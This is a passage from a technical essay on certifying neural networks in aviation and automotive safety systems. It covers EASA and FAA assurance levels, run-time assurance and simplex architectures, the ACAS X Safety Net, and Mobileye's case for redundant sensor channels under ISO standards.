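In November 2025, EASA began turning its guidance into rules by publishing a draft for comment, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second notice for 2026. That notice would adapt the general specifications to particular fields such as airworthiness, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article for drone pilots.

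The article also describes limits that differ from those in Issue 02. The proposed rules exclude systems that could fail catastrophically, and they use assurance levels from AL 2 to AL 6. If AL 2 corresponds to the category just below catastrophic, the rules might allow a single network to perform a hazardous function, which Issue 02 does not. That inference rests on a short summary written for another audience. The article does not mention reductions for redundant networks.

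EASA then released a draft of Issue 03 in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The draft adds Level 3 and more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

The draft also appears to contain a new reason for lowering an assurance level. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, EASA proposes to recognise a "net safety benefit". A conventional safety assessment considers only the harm a system could do by failing. Suppose a network warns pilots of runway overruns and prevents many more accidents than its false warnings cause. Under the proposal, a dedicated EASA board could lower the network's required assurance level by one. The board could not do this for the most catastrophic failure conditions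 or go below a fixed minimum level.

Developers could get this credit for a single network, unlike the credit for dissimilar redundancy. They would have to show better safety across the whole operation instead of independence between channels. A second network might help if it measurably reduced the number of accidents, but they would get no credit merely because it differed from the first.

The proposal weakens one possible defence of the ban, that a learned component's assurance level must never go down. EASA told the regulators' conference that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". If the essay's account is right, the agency considers a lower level compatible with that principle when there is evidence of a compensating benefit. Supporters of redundancy can argue that measured joint errors are similar evidence. Such measurements are arguably more direct, because they concern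 the failure the assurance level is meant to prevent.

### The industry standard

The standard that would give manufacturers an accepted process for learned components is unfinished. It will appear as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE members sent about 1,800 comments on a draft in a ballot that ended in April 2025, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more until mid-September. At that time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. By October 2026, EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, gave a target of 31 December 2026, with worked use cases to follow in mid-2027.

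SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first issue of their draft standard to supervised learning with models that do not change in service, and to level C for aircraft. For ground systems, the draft goes up to SWAL 2 and AL 3, but EASA excludes both levels. An air traffic supplier could therefore follow the standard at these levels and still find EASA unwilling to accept the application.

The draft leaves the existing system-level standards in place. Engineers would still assign levels with ARP4754 and then pass each constituent to the new process, which fits the narrow reading of EASA's ban. But according to the committee's slides, nobody can use the new standard if the outcome of the functional hazard assessment is above level C. That assessment ranks the severity of failures before engineers divide a function between items. Two level C networks could share a hazardous function if "outcome"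 means the level of each item after allocation, but not if it means the severity of the failure.

Two other statements on the slides bear on the purpose of redundancy. One is that a deployed model "is software", which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but the other is that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Ideally, a conventional program has no known errors that matter when it is certified, and a second program guards against those that nobody found. A network, however, is certified with an accepted error rate, and its developers may even have a list of images it gets wrong. Before certification, they could run a second network on those images and count how many it also gets wrong. Developers of a conventional program cannot run such a test for errors they have not found.

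### The American approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects rather than follow EASA's plan of writing general guidance before approving the first applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the seven principles in the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. One is to use the existing certification framework unless it is clearly insufficient. Another is to start with narrow functions of low criticality and expand as confidence grows. The FAA also intends to approve "learned" systems, which no longer change, before "learning" systems, which still do.

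None of the seven principles forbids reducing a level for redundant networks. A manufacturer could argue that ARP4754 is part of the existing framework and that its table should apply. The FAA would decide this through an issue paper, its counterpart to EASA's certification review item.

The FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on a network that recommends altitudes shows how the process works. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules. The approved issue paper applies to several of the FAA's standards for aircraft equipment. But Collins chose a level D function in which the pilot makes the decision. The function needed no reduction in assurance level, so the agreement sets no precedent for using two networks developed to a lower level in place of one developed to a higher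 level.

The FAA and EASA may be closer in practice than their documents suggest, since both are starting with frozen networks and modest functions. The FAA has left open whether dissimilar redundancy can earn credit, which EASA withholds for now. A manufacturer who wants to test the argument for redundancy would therefore find it easier to begin with the FAA, though FAA approval would not oblige EASA to agree.

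### What the ban costs

Supporters of the credit point out that without it, manufacturers have less reason to build diverse systems. On the cost scale used by Sorokos and colleagues, adding a second level C network doubles the cost from 20 to 40, excluding the cost of another set of training data.

A manufacturer will sometimes do better to spend money on improving the first network than on building a second. If both networks would fail in low sun, adding low-sun images to the first network's training data does more for safety than building a second network with the same weakness. The downside of withholding the credit depends on how often dissimilar networks would have caught each other's errors.

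The ban also leaves manufacturers a reason to add a second network. It applies to assurance levels, but EASA separately asks manufacturers to estimate the probability of each failure mode, taking account of any processing after the model. A monitor that compares the outputs of two networks could count as such processing. Suppose the safety assessment allows one undetected misreading in 10,000 images and a single network makes one in 1,000. The manufacturer could add a second network, run both on a large set of images, and show that they make matching errors on fewer than one in 10,000. Both networks would remain at level C, but the measured reduction in undetected errors would allow the system to meet the requirement.

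The more serious difficulty concerns EASA's promise to revisit the ban after gaining experience. Experience with single networks will show how often one network fails and whether learning assurance works, but not how often two fail together. If the ban discourages manufacturers from flying pairs of networks, the agency may reach its review in several years without the evidence it would need to change the rule.

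One way around this is to collect the evidence before granting any credit. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft of Issue 03 allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data to build up service experience. A manufacturer could fly two networks this way, with neither affecting the aircraft, and record every image that both misread. It would still have to pay for the second network with no assurance that EASA would eventually accept it as a reason to lower either network's level.

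## The case for pairing a learned component with a conventional one

A manufacturer who gets no credit for a second network could make the second channel an ordinary program instead. Supporters of this approach think credit should go to pairing a component that learned from examples with one that engineers wrote from requirements. Two networks may fail together because their training data share a gap, whereas a program has no training data. Reviewers can also trace the program to its requirements and hold it to level A by methods that regulators already accept. If the program can overrule the network, nobody has to show that the network is always right.

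*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting a learned controller's "operational authority" rather than making the controller fully verifiable. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes the stronger claim that the architecture keeps any surprises that remain in the learned component from affecting safety. Similarly, according to *GURU* (2026), the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models to fill the roles that matter for safety.

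### The simplex architecture

The usual form of this pairing is the simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 conference paper and its aerospace use to Lui Sha, who in 2001 called it "using simplicity to control complexity". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the parts. An unverified complex controller normally runs the machine. A verified safety controller may perform less well, but it stays within known limits. A monitor checks whether the machine is about to violate those limits, and decision logic operates a switch that hands control to the safety controller.

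The switch has to act early enough for the safety controller to succeed. Suppose a network steers a drone towards the edge of its permitted area at speed $v$. The monitor and switch take $t$ seconds to react, after which the drone brakes with deceleration $a$. It needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, that is $10 + 50 = 60$ metres. If the monitor waits until the drone is 50 metres from the edge, even a flawless safety controller will overshoot. If it steps in at 200 metres, the drone is safe but the network can use much less of the area. The calculation does not depend on how the network chooses its commands, which makes the method attractive for components that nobody can analyse.

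A provably safe fallback can be difficult to create. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a design that removes the need for one by checking commands while the system runs. The fallback may even be incorrect, because a trusted decision module tests the commands it proposes and keeps the last sequence that passed. Safety then depends entirely on the decision module, which must predict the effect of each command reliably and quickly.

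### Run-time assurance and ASTM F3269

Run-time assurance is the general name for watching an unverified function in operation and stepping in when it misbehaves. The standards body ASTM International first wrote it up for unmanned aircraft in 2017, as F3269. The revised edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), presents it as an alternative to assurance at the design stage, or as an addition to it. Four kinds of assured component surround the unverified one:

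- The input manager checks sensor data for consistency and passes on only data that the other components may rely on.
- The safety monitor judges whether the network, or the aircraft as a whole, is misbehaving.
- The switch connects either the network or a recovery function to the aircraft.
- A recovery function puts the aircraft in a safe state, for instance by returning it to level flight or landing it.

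The monitor does not have to observe the network. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include members of the group that revised the standard, describe a German cargo drone whose monitor detects when the drone crosses the boundary of the permitted area. The system then ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area.

Designers work out which assurance level the network's function would need, then develop all the surrounding components to that level. At every point in the network's operating range, these components must include a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If the network can fly the aircraft at 60 knots but the recovery function works only above 90, engineers must either build another recovery function or restrict the network to speeds above 90.

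Several monitors may give conflicting advice. A terrain monitor could call for a climb while a traffic monitor calls for a descent, so the designer has to set clear priorities between them. NASA built a version with multiple monitors, the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture.

One of the standard's examples, from Mike Vukas of the FAA, is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over, and the pilot can also disengage the autopilot and fly by hand. Run-time assurance can allow more than proposals limited to frozen networks, because it does not rely on the network behaving as it did in testing. For the same reason, the working group wanted manufacturers to be able to upgrade the unverified function after certification with few changes to the approval. A manufacturer that relied on two dissimilar networks and upgraded one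 would have to check again that it did not share the other's errors.

### Which member needs which level

ASTM defines the function inside this architecture as unassured, so it may have no assurance level. But ARP4754 requires at least level C for every member of a set for a catastrophic failure. Fenn and colleagues examined several architectures under the aviation rules. The table shows the levels when the whole function needs level A.

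| Pattern | How it works | Conventional part | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-monitor | A monitor blocks or flags outputs it finds invalid | A | C |
| Backup | The network reports its own failure and a backup takes over | A | C |
| Run-time assurance | A monitor switches from the network to a backup | A | C |
| Input partitioning | A rule sends some inputs to a conventional channel and the rest to the network | A | A |

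An active-monitor design protects against wrong outputs but provides nothing in their place, so it suits functions that the aircraft can do without. A backup design provides a replacement output, but it depends on the network detecting its own errors, and Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that the software around a perception network can detect them. Run-time assurance combines the two designs.

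Take an imaginary aircraft in which a network $N$ chooses elevator commands that save fuel. A monitor $M$ predicts the load on the structure, a recovery function $R$ can hold the aircraft in steady flight, and a switch $S$ connects one or the other to the elevator. An input manager $I$ supplies all of them with sensor data. Overloading the structure is catastrophic, and errors can cause it in five ways:

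| Functional failure set | What happens |
|---|---|
| $\{N, M\}$ | The network gives a dangerous command and the monitor misses it |
| $\{N, R\}$ | The monitor catches it, but the recovery function also gives a dangerous command |
| $\{M, R\}$ | The monitor raises a false alarm and the recovery function gives a dangerous command |
| $\{S\}$ | The switch sends a dangerous command by itself |
| $\{I\}$ | Wrong data mislead the network, the monitor and the recovery function |

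The switch and the input manager each need level A because either can cause the accident alone. If the network is at level C, the monitor and the recovery function must both be at level A, and this also satisfies the third set. On the cost scale of Sorokos and colleagues, four items at level A and one at level C cost 220. The recovery function and input manager alone would cost 100, so the pairing makes sense only if the network saves enough fuel to justify the extra 120. Fenn and colleagues add that engineers usually expect a monitor to be much cheaper than the function it checks, but that this may not be true for networks.

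They attach three conditions to run-time assurance at level A. First, the network must reach at least level C, and the manufacturer may take the credit only once in the design. Second, the monitor must correctly detect every failure of the network under all operating conditions. Third, no failure of the network may disable the monitor. Engineers can probably meet the third condition by isolating the monitor from the network, but Fenn and colleagues doubt that the first two are feasible. Even level C is difficult, as the team behind the Runway Sign Classifier found when it could not trace its networks to requirements.

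EASA's limits permit the allocation only under the narrow reading of its ban on reductions, and only if the four level A components are outside the constituent that contains the network. Under the broad reading, the network would need level A, which EASA does not accept.

A conventional component could still be useful on the broad reading, because EASA allows architectural changes to make up for learning assurance objectives that a manufacturer has only partly met. A monitor might therefore help a level C network gain approval at level C, even though it could not lower a function from level A to level C.

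### The Safety Net for collision avoidance

ACAS X, the planned successor to the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, tells pilots to climb, descend or turn away from another aircraft. Its designers calculated how good each instruction would be in each possible encounter and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current encounter and issues the instruction with the highest score. The raw table needs hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced version for turns needs about 4, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. A neural network can approximate the table in far less space, but with some errors.

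In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) correct those mistakes with an ordinary program. They worked with two simplified, public versions of the system, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They trained networks on every entry in the reference tables, holding none back for testing because the aim was to memorise a known function. They then ran every entry through the networks and stored each one the networks got wrong, with the right instruction, in a small lookup table. In use, a check module searches that table first and consults the network only if it finds nothing.

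| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries in the reference tables | about 2.2 million | about 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Average time per answer | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The corrections number roughly 7,500 for turns and 800,000 for climbs and descents. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the turn networks make errors where an angle jumps from +180 to −180 degrees, which are the same direction. More generally, the right instruction changes abruptly at certain boundaries, and a network has to reproduce those boundaries exactly.

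Both systems would fit in the flight computer's memory. The corrections take up nearly all the space in VCAS, but a more compact format would shrink the whole system to an estimated 20 MiB. The team measured response times on a workstation rather than on aircraft hardware, but these times leave a very large margin because ACAS X updates its advice only about once a second. The main drawback was training time, which was 77 hours for HCAS and 269 for VCAS.

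The combined system is guaranteed to give the same instruction as the reference table at every point on the table's grid. Real encounters fall between those points, and the Safety Net rounds them to the nearest one. At large height differences the points are 1,000 feet apart, so it treats an aircraft 4,400 feet above as if it were 4,000 feet above. The original system instead blends the scores of neighbouring points, and may give a different instruction. An earlier Safety Net, which Damour and colleagues built in 2021, came with a proof of agreement across continuous regions, but only for one pair of speeds and one time to closest approach.

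The simplified tables also leave out a great deal. In HCAS, for example, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and one network covers about 54,000 entries, whereas the corresponding part of the full system would have about 1.2 billion. The check shows only that the system matches the table, so it cannot detect mistakes in the table.

None of this lowers the network's assurance level. Fenn and colleagues class the 2021 version as input partitioning and regard it as effectively a single channel. Either the lookup table or the network handles a given encounter, with no backup, so every part needs the full level. Christensen and colleagues write that a wrong instruction could be catastrophic. If a safety assessment confirmed this, the network would need level A, and EASA's cap would exclude it even if it matched the table perfectly.

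The Safety Net provides better evidence. Developers normally have to estimate how a network will perform on untested inputs, but here they tested every input on the grid and counted the errors. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective on generalisation, with a gap of exactly zero over the grid. Testing every input was possible because the reference tables already held the right answer for each entry, and no such table exists for camera images.

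### When no ordinary program can judge the scene

The drone's monitor needed only position and speed, which conventional instruments measure. A monitor for a pedestrian detector would have to detect pedestrians itself, and engineers use neural networks for that task because they do not know how to write a conventional program to do it.

Checking a network's detections also cannot reveal a pedestrian it missed. Fenn and colleagues discuss a method from the car industry that enlarges each box a network draws until it is certain to contain the whole object. The proof requires the original box to overlap the object at least slightly, so the method does not help when the network misses a pedestrian and draws no box.

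Many out-of-distribution discriminators that could screen out unfamiliar images are themselves learned, so they cannot serve as the conventional component in the pair. They can also miss dangerous images that look familiar. Fenn and colleagues call these "surprises", and it is hard to write requirements for a monitor that must catch something nobody has thought of.

Developing the monitor to level A does not solve this problem. Level A gives confidence that the code meets its requirements, but those requirements may be weak. A monitor that only rejects runways wider than half the image will pass most wrong runways, however carefully a team codes it. For any error the monitor cannot detect, the failure set shrinks from $\{N, M\}$ to $\{N\}$, and the network must again meet level A. The credit therefore depends on which errors the monitor can detect, and its assurance level does not measure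 that.

A weak checker can also raise too many false alarms. Suppose a network misplaces the runway on 1 approach in 1,000, and a checker catches 90% of those errors but raises a false alarm on 1% of good approaches. Over 10,000 approaches, the network makes ten errors and the checker catches nine. The checker also causes about 100 unnecessary go-arounds, so pilots see about eleven false alarms for every real one.

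The network and the checker may also share a camera. Dirt on the lens can blind both, so the camera forms a failure set of its own. A separate sensor for the checker would remove that link, but the checker might see less well. Jha, Rushby and Shankar, whom Fenn and colleagues quote, argue that the main system's perception will "surely be better resourced" than the monitor's, and that monitors should use the same inputs. EASA advises manufacturers who duplicate a function to check that supposedly independent items have "uncorrelated errors". The same check would be sensible for a network paired with a conventional program, because both can fail in fog.

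### Geometric checks, cautious fallbacks and narrower conditions

A checker can be useful without recognising what is in the image. The width of a runway in pixels is roughly

$$w = \frac{fW}{d},$$

where $W$ is its real width, $d$ is its distance and $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a runway 45 metres wide, 3 kilometres away, and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, $w$ is 30. If the network outlines something 60 pixels wide, a short program can reject it. The program needs a runway database and a position from satellite navigation, so it is no help to a network meant to take over when navigation fails. Nor would it notice a lorry parked on the runway.

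A program can use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to check for any solid object in the vehicle's path. Engineers can calculate in advance what such a check will miss. At a distance of 50 metres, beams 0.4 degrees apart are about 35 centimetres apart, so a child 1.2 metres tall would interrupt at least three of them, but a box 20 centimetres high could fit between two. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites a design of this kind, Perception Simplex, which aims to keep collision avoidance verifiable when the main obstacle detector fails. The check cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a post or predict that someone on the pavement is about to step into the road, so it can only prevent collisions with objects already in the vehicle's path.

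Designers can also make the fallback cautious enough to use whenever the two components disagree, without determining which is right. If they disagree about the runway, for example, the aircraft climbs away and tries again. This works where the safe action is available and causes little disruption, as when a taxiing aircraft can stop. But hard braking on a motorway is itself dangerous, and an aircraft short of fuel cannot keep going around. The 2017 edition of F3269 directed manufacturers to minimise nuisance triggers because they undermine users' confidence. It also treated repeated recoveries in one flight as a possible sign that the main function was malfunctioning.

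Another cautious fallback replaces a doubtful value instead of the whole controller. If a network that estimates a road's grip reports high uncertainty, the car can use a value for a slippery road instead. Fenn and colleagues object that the network may report low uncertainty for a wrong estimate, which would not trigger the replacement.

The remaining option is to narrow the operational design domain until the checker can handle everything in it, as F3269 does when it forbids operation wherever a monitor or recovery function is missing. A manufacturer might allow a runway finder to work only in daylight, in good visibility and at airports whose runways are in its database. Fenn and colleagues describe a monitor with its own sensor that watches for conditions known to degrade the network, such as low light. Such a monitor protects only against conditions that engineers have already identified.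 An airline can accept a short list of airports, but on almost every journey a car on public roads meets scenes that its checker cannot judge, and excluding them all would leave few situations in which the network could be used.

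## The case for separate sensing channels in automotive perception

A checker that shares a camera with the network it checks can fail for the same reason as the network, such as dirt on the lens. Some developers of self-driving cars conclude that the most useful difference between two perception channels is in the physics of their sensors. A camera records light, a radar analyses echoes of radio waves, and a lidar uses laser pulses. If a low sun dazzles the camera, the radar echo from a pedestrian does not change. On this view, both channels can be learned components because they would fail for different reasons.

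Separate sensors also make shared pretraining less likely, because weights learned from photographs are much less useful for a network that processes radar echoes. Shared pretraining may have linked the two networks in the Runway Sign Classifier.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue for this view mathematically in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The table lists the strengths and weaknesses they give for each sensor.

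| Sensor | Strengths | Typical causes of error |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Fine detail, texture, low price | Low sun and bad weather, and difficulty in estimating distance |
| Radar | Direct measurement, works in bad weather | Irrelevant metal objects |
| Lidar | Direct measurement | Fog, heavy rain and snow |

### Approximate independence

Shashua is the chief executive of Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Under the paper's target, a self-driving car should cause at most one accident in $10^9$ hours. At that rate, someone who drove 300 hours a year, which is more than the average American spends on the road, would cause one accident every 3.3 million years on average. Testing a perception system directly against the target would require recording about 3.3 million cars for a year.

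Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three subsystems that use different technologies and are engineered independently. Each judges whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car treats the situation as safe if at least two judge it safe. A subsystem can make two kinds of serious mistake. In a miss, it judges a dangerous situation safe. In a ghost, it judges a safe situation dangerous, which could make the car brake hard in front of a following vehicle.

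The paper does not assume full independence. It calls two kinds of failure, $r_1$ and $r_2$, "one side $c$-approximate independent" if

$$P(r_1 \text{ and } r_2) \leq c \, P(r_1) \, P(r_2).$$

With $c = 1$, the two failures coincide no more often than independent failures would. A larger $c$ allows them to coincide more often.

Suppose each subsystem has a probability of at most $p$ of a miss, and the same for a ghost. The vote produces a miss only if at least two subsystems miss together. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is at most $3cp^2$. The same limit applies to ghosts, and the two together give

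$$P(\text{miss or ghost}) \leq 6cp^2.$$

If $c = 1$ and $p = 10^{-5}$, the bound is $6 \times 10^{-10}$, which meets the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that developers can test each subsystem separately and need on the order of $10^5$ examples instead of $10^9$. Measured in hours, $10^5$ is about as much driving as 330 cars do in a year.

The saving depends on $c$, for which the paper gives no value. Any two channels satisfy the definition if $c$ is large enough. Two channels that always fail together satisfy it with $c = 1/p$, which is 100,000 in this example. At $p = 10^{-5}$, the bound meets the target only if $c$ is below about 1.7, which means that at most about one in 60,000 failures in one channel can coincide with the same kind of failure in another.

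Better subsystems can compensate for a larger $c$. This table shows the failure rate each subsystem would need, and the average time between failures at that rate.

| $c$ | Largest acceptable $p$ per hour | Hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | about 77,000 |
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | about 770,000 |
| 10,000 | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | about 7.7 million |

The required time grows only with the square root of $c$, so even with $c = 10{,}000$ it is far below a billion hours. A strength of the argument is that it does not need perfect independence. But developers have to know roughly which row applies to their system, and $c$ may rise as they improve the subsystems. The errors that are easiest to fix may be those that affect only one sensor, and fixing them would leave a larger share of errors from difficult situations that affect several sensors.

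Bad weather shows how $c$ could reach 100. Suppose all the failures of two channels occur in the worst 1% of driving conditions. If each channel fails once in 100,000 hours overall, it fails once in 1,000 hours in those conditions. Even if the failures are independent within that 1%, the chance that both occur in a given hour is

$$0.01 \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-8},$$

which is 100 times the figure for full independence.

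### Fog

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidars, but argue that the two sensors would make different mistakes. A camera might miss an object, while a lidar might report a ghost because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. They count misses and ghosts separately, so these two errors do not together produce a wrong vote. They also expect the lidar's warnings to make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

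Among other failures, a lidar in fog can report a nearby object that isn't there, or miss a distant car because the fog weakens its laser pulses. Two subsystems can also miss the same object for unrelated reasons. For example, a camera network may miss a lorry stopped on a motorway because of fog, while the radar software discards the lorry's echo because most echoes from stationary metal come from signs and bridges. Even if the lidar detects the lorry, the other two outvote it.

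These two misses have different physical causes, but the conditions that trigger them may occur together. Fog makes collisions more likely, and collisions leave stopped vehicles on the road. To show that $c$ is small, developers therefore have to study how difficult situations combine on real roads as well as how each sensor works.

### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye's version of the idea has two channels instead of three. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, one channel uses only cameras and the other combines radar and lidar. Each builds its own complete model of the car's surroundings. Many other developers first combine data from all the sensors into a single model, a method known as sensor fusion. Mobileye says its approach reduces the driving data needed for validation from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands.

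Mobileye's case for separate sensing channels is a company's claim about its own product, and it depends on multiplying the two channels' failure rates. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020) gives the calculation. Weast worked for Intel, Mobileye's majority owner. The goal is no more than one safety-relevant sensing failure in $10^7$ hours. If each channel fails once in $10^4$ hours and the failures are fully independent, both fail together once in $10^8$ hours, a tenth as often as the goal allows.

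Weast's multiplication is conservative in treating two failures in the same hour as simultaneous, since they might be half an hour apart, but it leaves out shared causes. If one camera-channel failure in 1,000 coincides with a radar-lidar channel failure, both channels fail together once in $10^7$ hours and the design only just meets the goal. If one in 100 coincides, the design misses the goal by a factor of ten.

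Weast argues that sensor fusion gives up independence because the combined system needs every sensor to work. Mud on the camera lens could then degrade the car's only model. With two complete channels, the car could continue on radar and lidar. By Weast's figures, though, a channel that fails once in 10,000 hours is worse than a human driver, who causes an injury accident about once in 50,000 hours. The comparison is rough because not every sensing failure leads to a crash. Still, it suggests that a car with one working channel should find a safe place to stop rather than keep driving all day.

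A car with two channels also cannot take a majority vote. If it brakes whenever either channel reports danger, it misses a hazard only when both channels fail, but either channel alone can cause unnecessary braking. Suppose each channel falsely reports danger once in 10,000 hours. The car then brakes unnecessarily about once in 5,000 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars does so about once every five hours. Requiring both channels to agree would instead make misses more likely, as in the imaginary car with two braking programs. The $6cp^2$ limit covers both kinds of error, so it does not apply to two channels.

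Weast considers ghosts uncomfortable but not dangerous as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but notes in the same paper that human drivers often follow too closely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat ghosts at high speed as a safety problem.

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two separate fleets of test cars, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar. Shashua compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. Mobileye can use the two fleets to show that each channel can drive by itself and to estimate each channel's failure rate. But it cannot use them to measure how often the channels fail together, because the cars are not in the same place at the same time. Mobileye would have to run both channels in one car and compare their errors to measure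 that.

The Volkswagen ID. Buzz AD, an electric van intended as a robotaxi, has the sensors needed for such a comparison. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033* lists 13 cameras, nine lidars and five imaging radars. The plan was for the van to operate without a driver in the United States in the second half of 2026. Mobileye (2025) also expected driverless commercial service to begin in 2026.

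In July 2026, Mobileye (2026) reported that Volkswagen's MOIA had begun testing with members of the public in Hamburg, with safety drivers still in the vehicles. Mobileye also plans to launch its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027 (Popa, 2026).

In March 2026, the German certification company TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system after a year-long review, according to Mobileye (2026). The review covered Mobileye's processes, policies and division of responsibilities under an EU regulation on automated driving. Mobileye's announcement does not mention a test of whether the two channels fail independently.

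### What the standards allow

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it does not apply when the camera software works as built but the network misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448 covers this kind of problem, which is called a functional insufficiency. Low sun is a triggering condition, the circumstance that exposes the insufficiency.

ISO 21448 does not assign ASILs. The manufacturer sets a criterion for acceptable risk and gathers evidence that the car meets it, partly through test driving. Under this standard, any credit for separate sensors would therefore be a reduction in testing, which is the benefit Mobileye claims.

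The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers both kinds of problem in AI components. Clause 10 deals with the choice of AI technology, architecture and development measures, and clause 13 with safety analysis. In the August 2024 draft, ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so manufacturers have to write a safety argument for each project instead.

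The draft discusses architectural redundancy in an annex marked "informative", so it offers guidance and sets no requirements there. The introduction lists parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262 as the ones the document adapts for malfunctions. ASIL decomposition is in part 9, so there is no sign of a special decomposition rule for learned components.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, gives guidance on AI in safety functions for all industries. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. It covers diversity, ensembles (several models whose outputs the system combines) and supervision of a model by another component. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers the same measures and is not specific to cars either. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts TR 5469's redundancy patterns for road vehicles, but ISO 26262 sets the rules for lowering an ASIL.

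None of these documents therefore appears to let a manufacturer lower an ASIL simply because two learned channels are diverse. The manufacturer can still try ordinary ASIL decomposition, which requires an analysis of dependent failures. If an assessor accepted the decomposition, the developers could use less rigorous methods to guard against malfunctions in each channel, but they would still have to show that the networks rarely miss pedestrians.

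ISO/PAS 8800 could make that analysis easier. It requires developers to identify any part of the input space where an AI system does not meet its safety requirements, and to report it to the engineers responsible for the wider system. Those engineers could compare the reports for the camera and radar-lidar channels. If both reports listed heavy snow, the engineers would have found a shared triggering condition. This comparison is much like aviation's common mode analysis, but it can reveal only weaknesses the developers already know about.

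### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

The British standards body BSI published a worked example of the new document. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a network that finds stop signs in video camera images. The imagined car has several parallel channels that send their results to a shared object database, which the car's decision software uses to choose how to act.

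Hawkins sets three main requirements:

- The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of one.
- It must seldom report a stop sign where there is none, because unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 95% figure is enough only because the car takes many images as it approaches a sign, and the decision software can combine them to make up for a few misses. But a network would also score 95% if it detected 19 of 20 signs in every image taken of them and never detected the twentieth. More images from the same camera would not help with that sign, but a second channel might if it did not have the same weakness.

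The developers in the example start from the weights of a network built for a self-driving truck. They train it on about 52,000 images from German roads, after removing signs that do not appear in Britain. People draw most of the boxes around the signs. Too few of the images show heavy rain, so the developers create artificial ones. They also use a generative AI model to add rain and glare, and a simple mathematical model to add fog.

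Hawkins identifies fog as especially difficult for this car's sensors. In tests with artificial haze, the chosen network meets its accuracy requirement up to a haze setting of 0.5. The example does not give the equivalent visibility in metres, so it does not show how thick a real fog the network could handle.

The car's other sensors would help with only some of these difficulties. Glare and darkness affect lidar much less, but a branch that hides the sign from the camera may also block the laser. Radar and lidar cannot detect whether a traffic light is red or green. Hawkins suggests that a system might use the car's GPS location to judge whether a stop sign is likely. This method does not depend on the weather, but it could be wrong about a temporary sign.

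Hawkins follows ISO/PAS 8800 in requiring an argument that the chosen architecture and development methods are effective. The example does not use the car's other channels to justify a lower ASIL for the detector. It also focuses on one camera network, so it does not show how a developer would prove that two channels are independent.

### What separate channels may share

The shared object database in Hawkins's example could undo some of the benefit of separate sensors. Its capacity is limited, so software must merge some objects and discard others. If the camera and radar both detect a cyclist but the software merges the cyclist with a nearby van, the car may lose track of the cyclist even though both sensors worked. Mobileye avoids this problem by keeping two complete models of the scene. Some component must still combine the two results, and under ASIL decomposition that component keeps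 the original ASIL.

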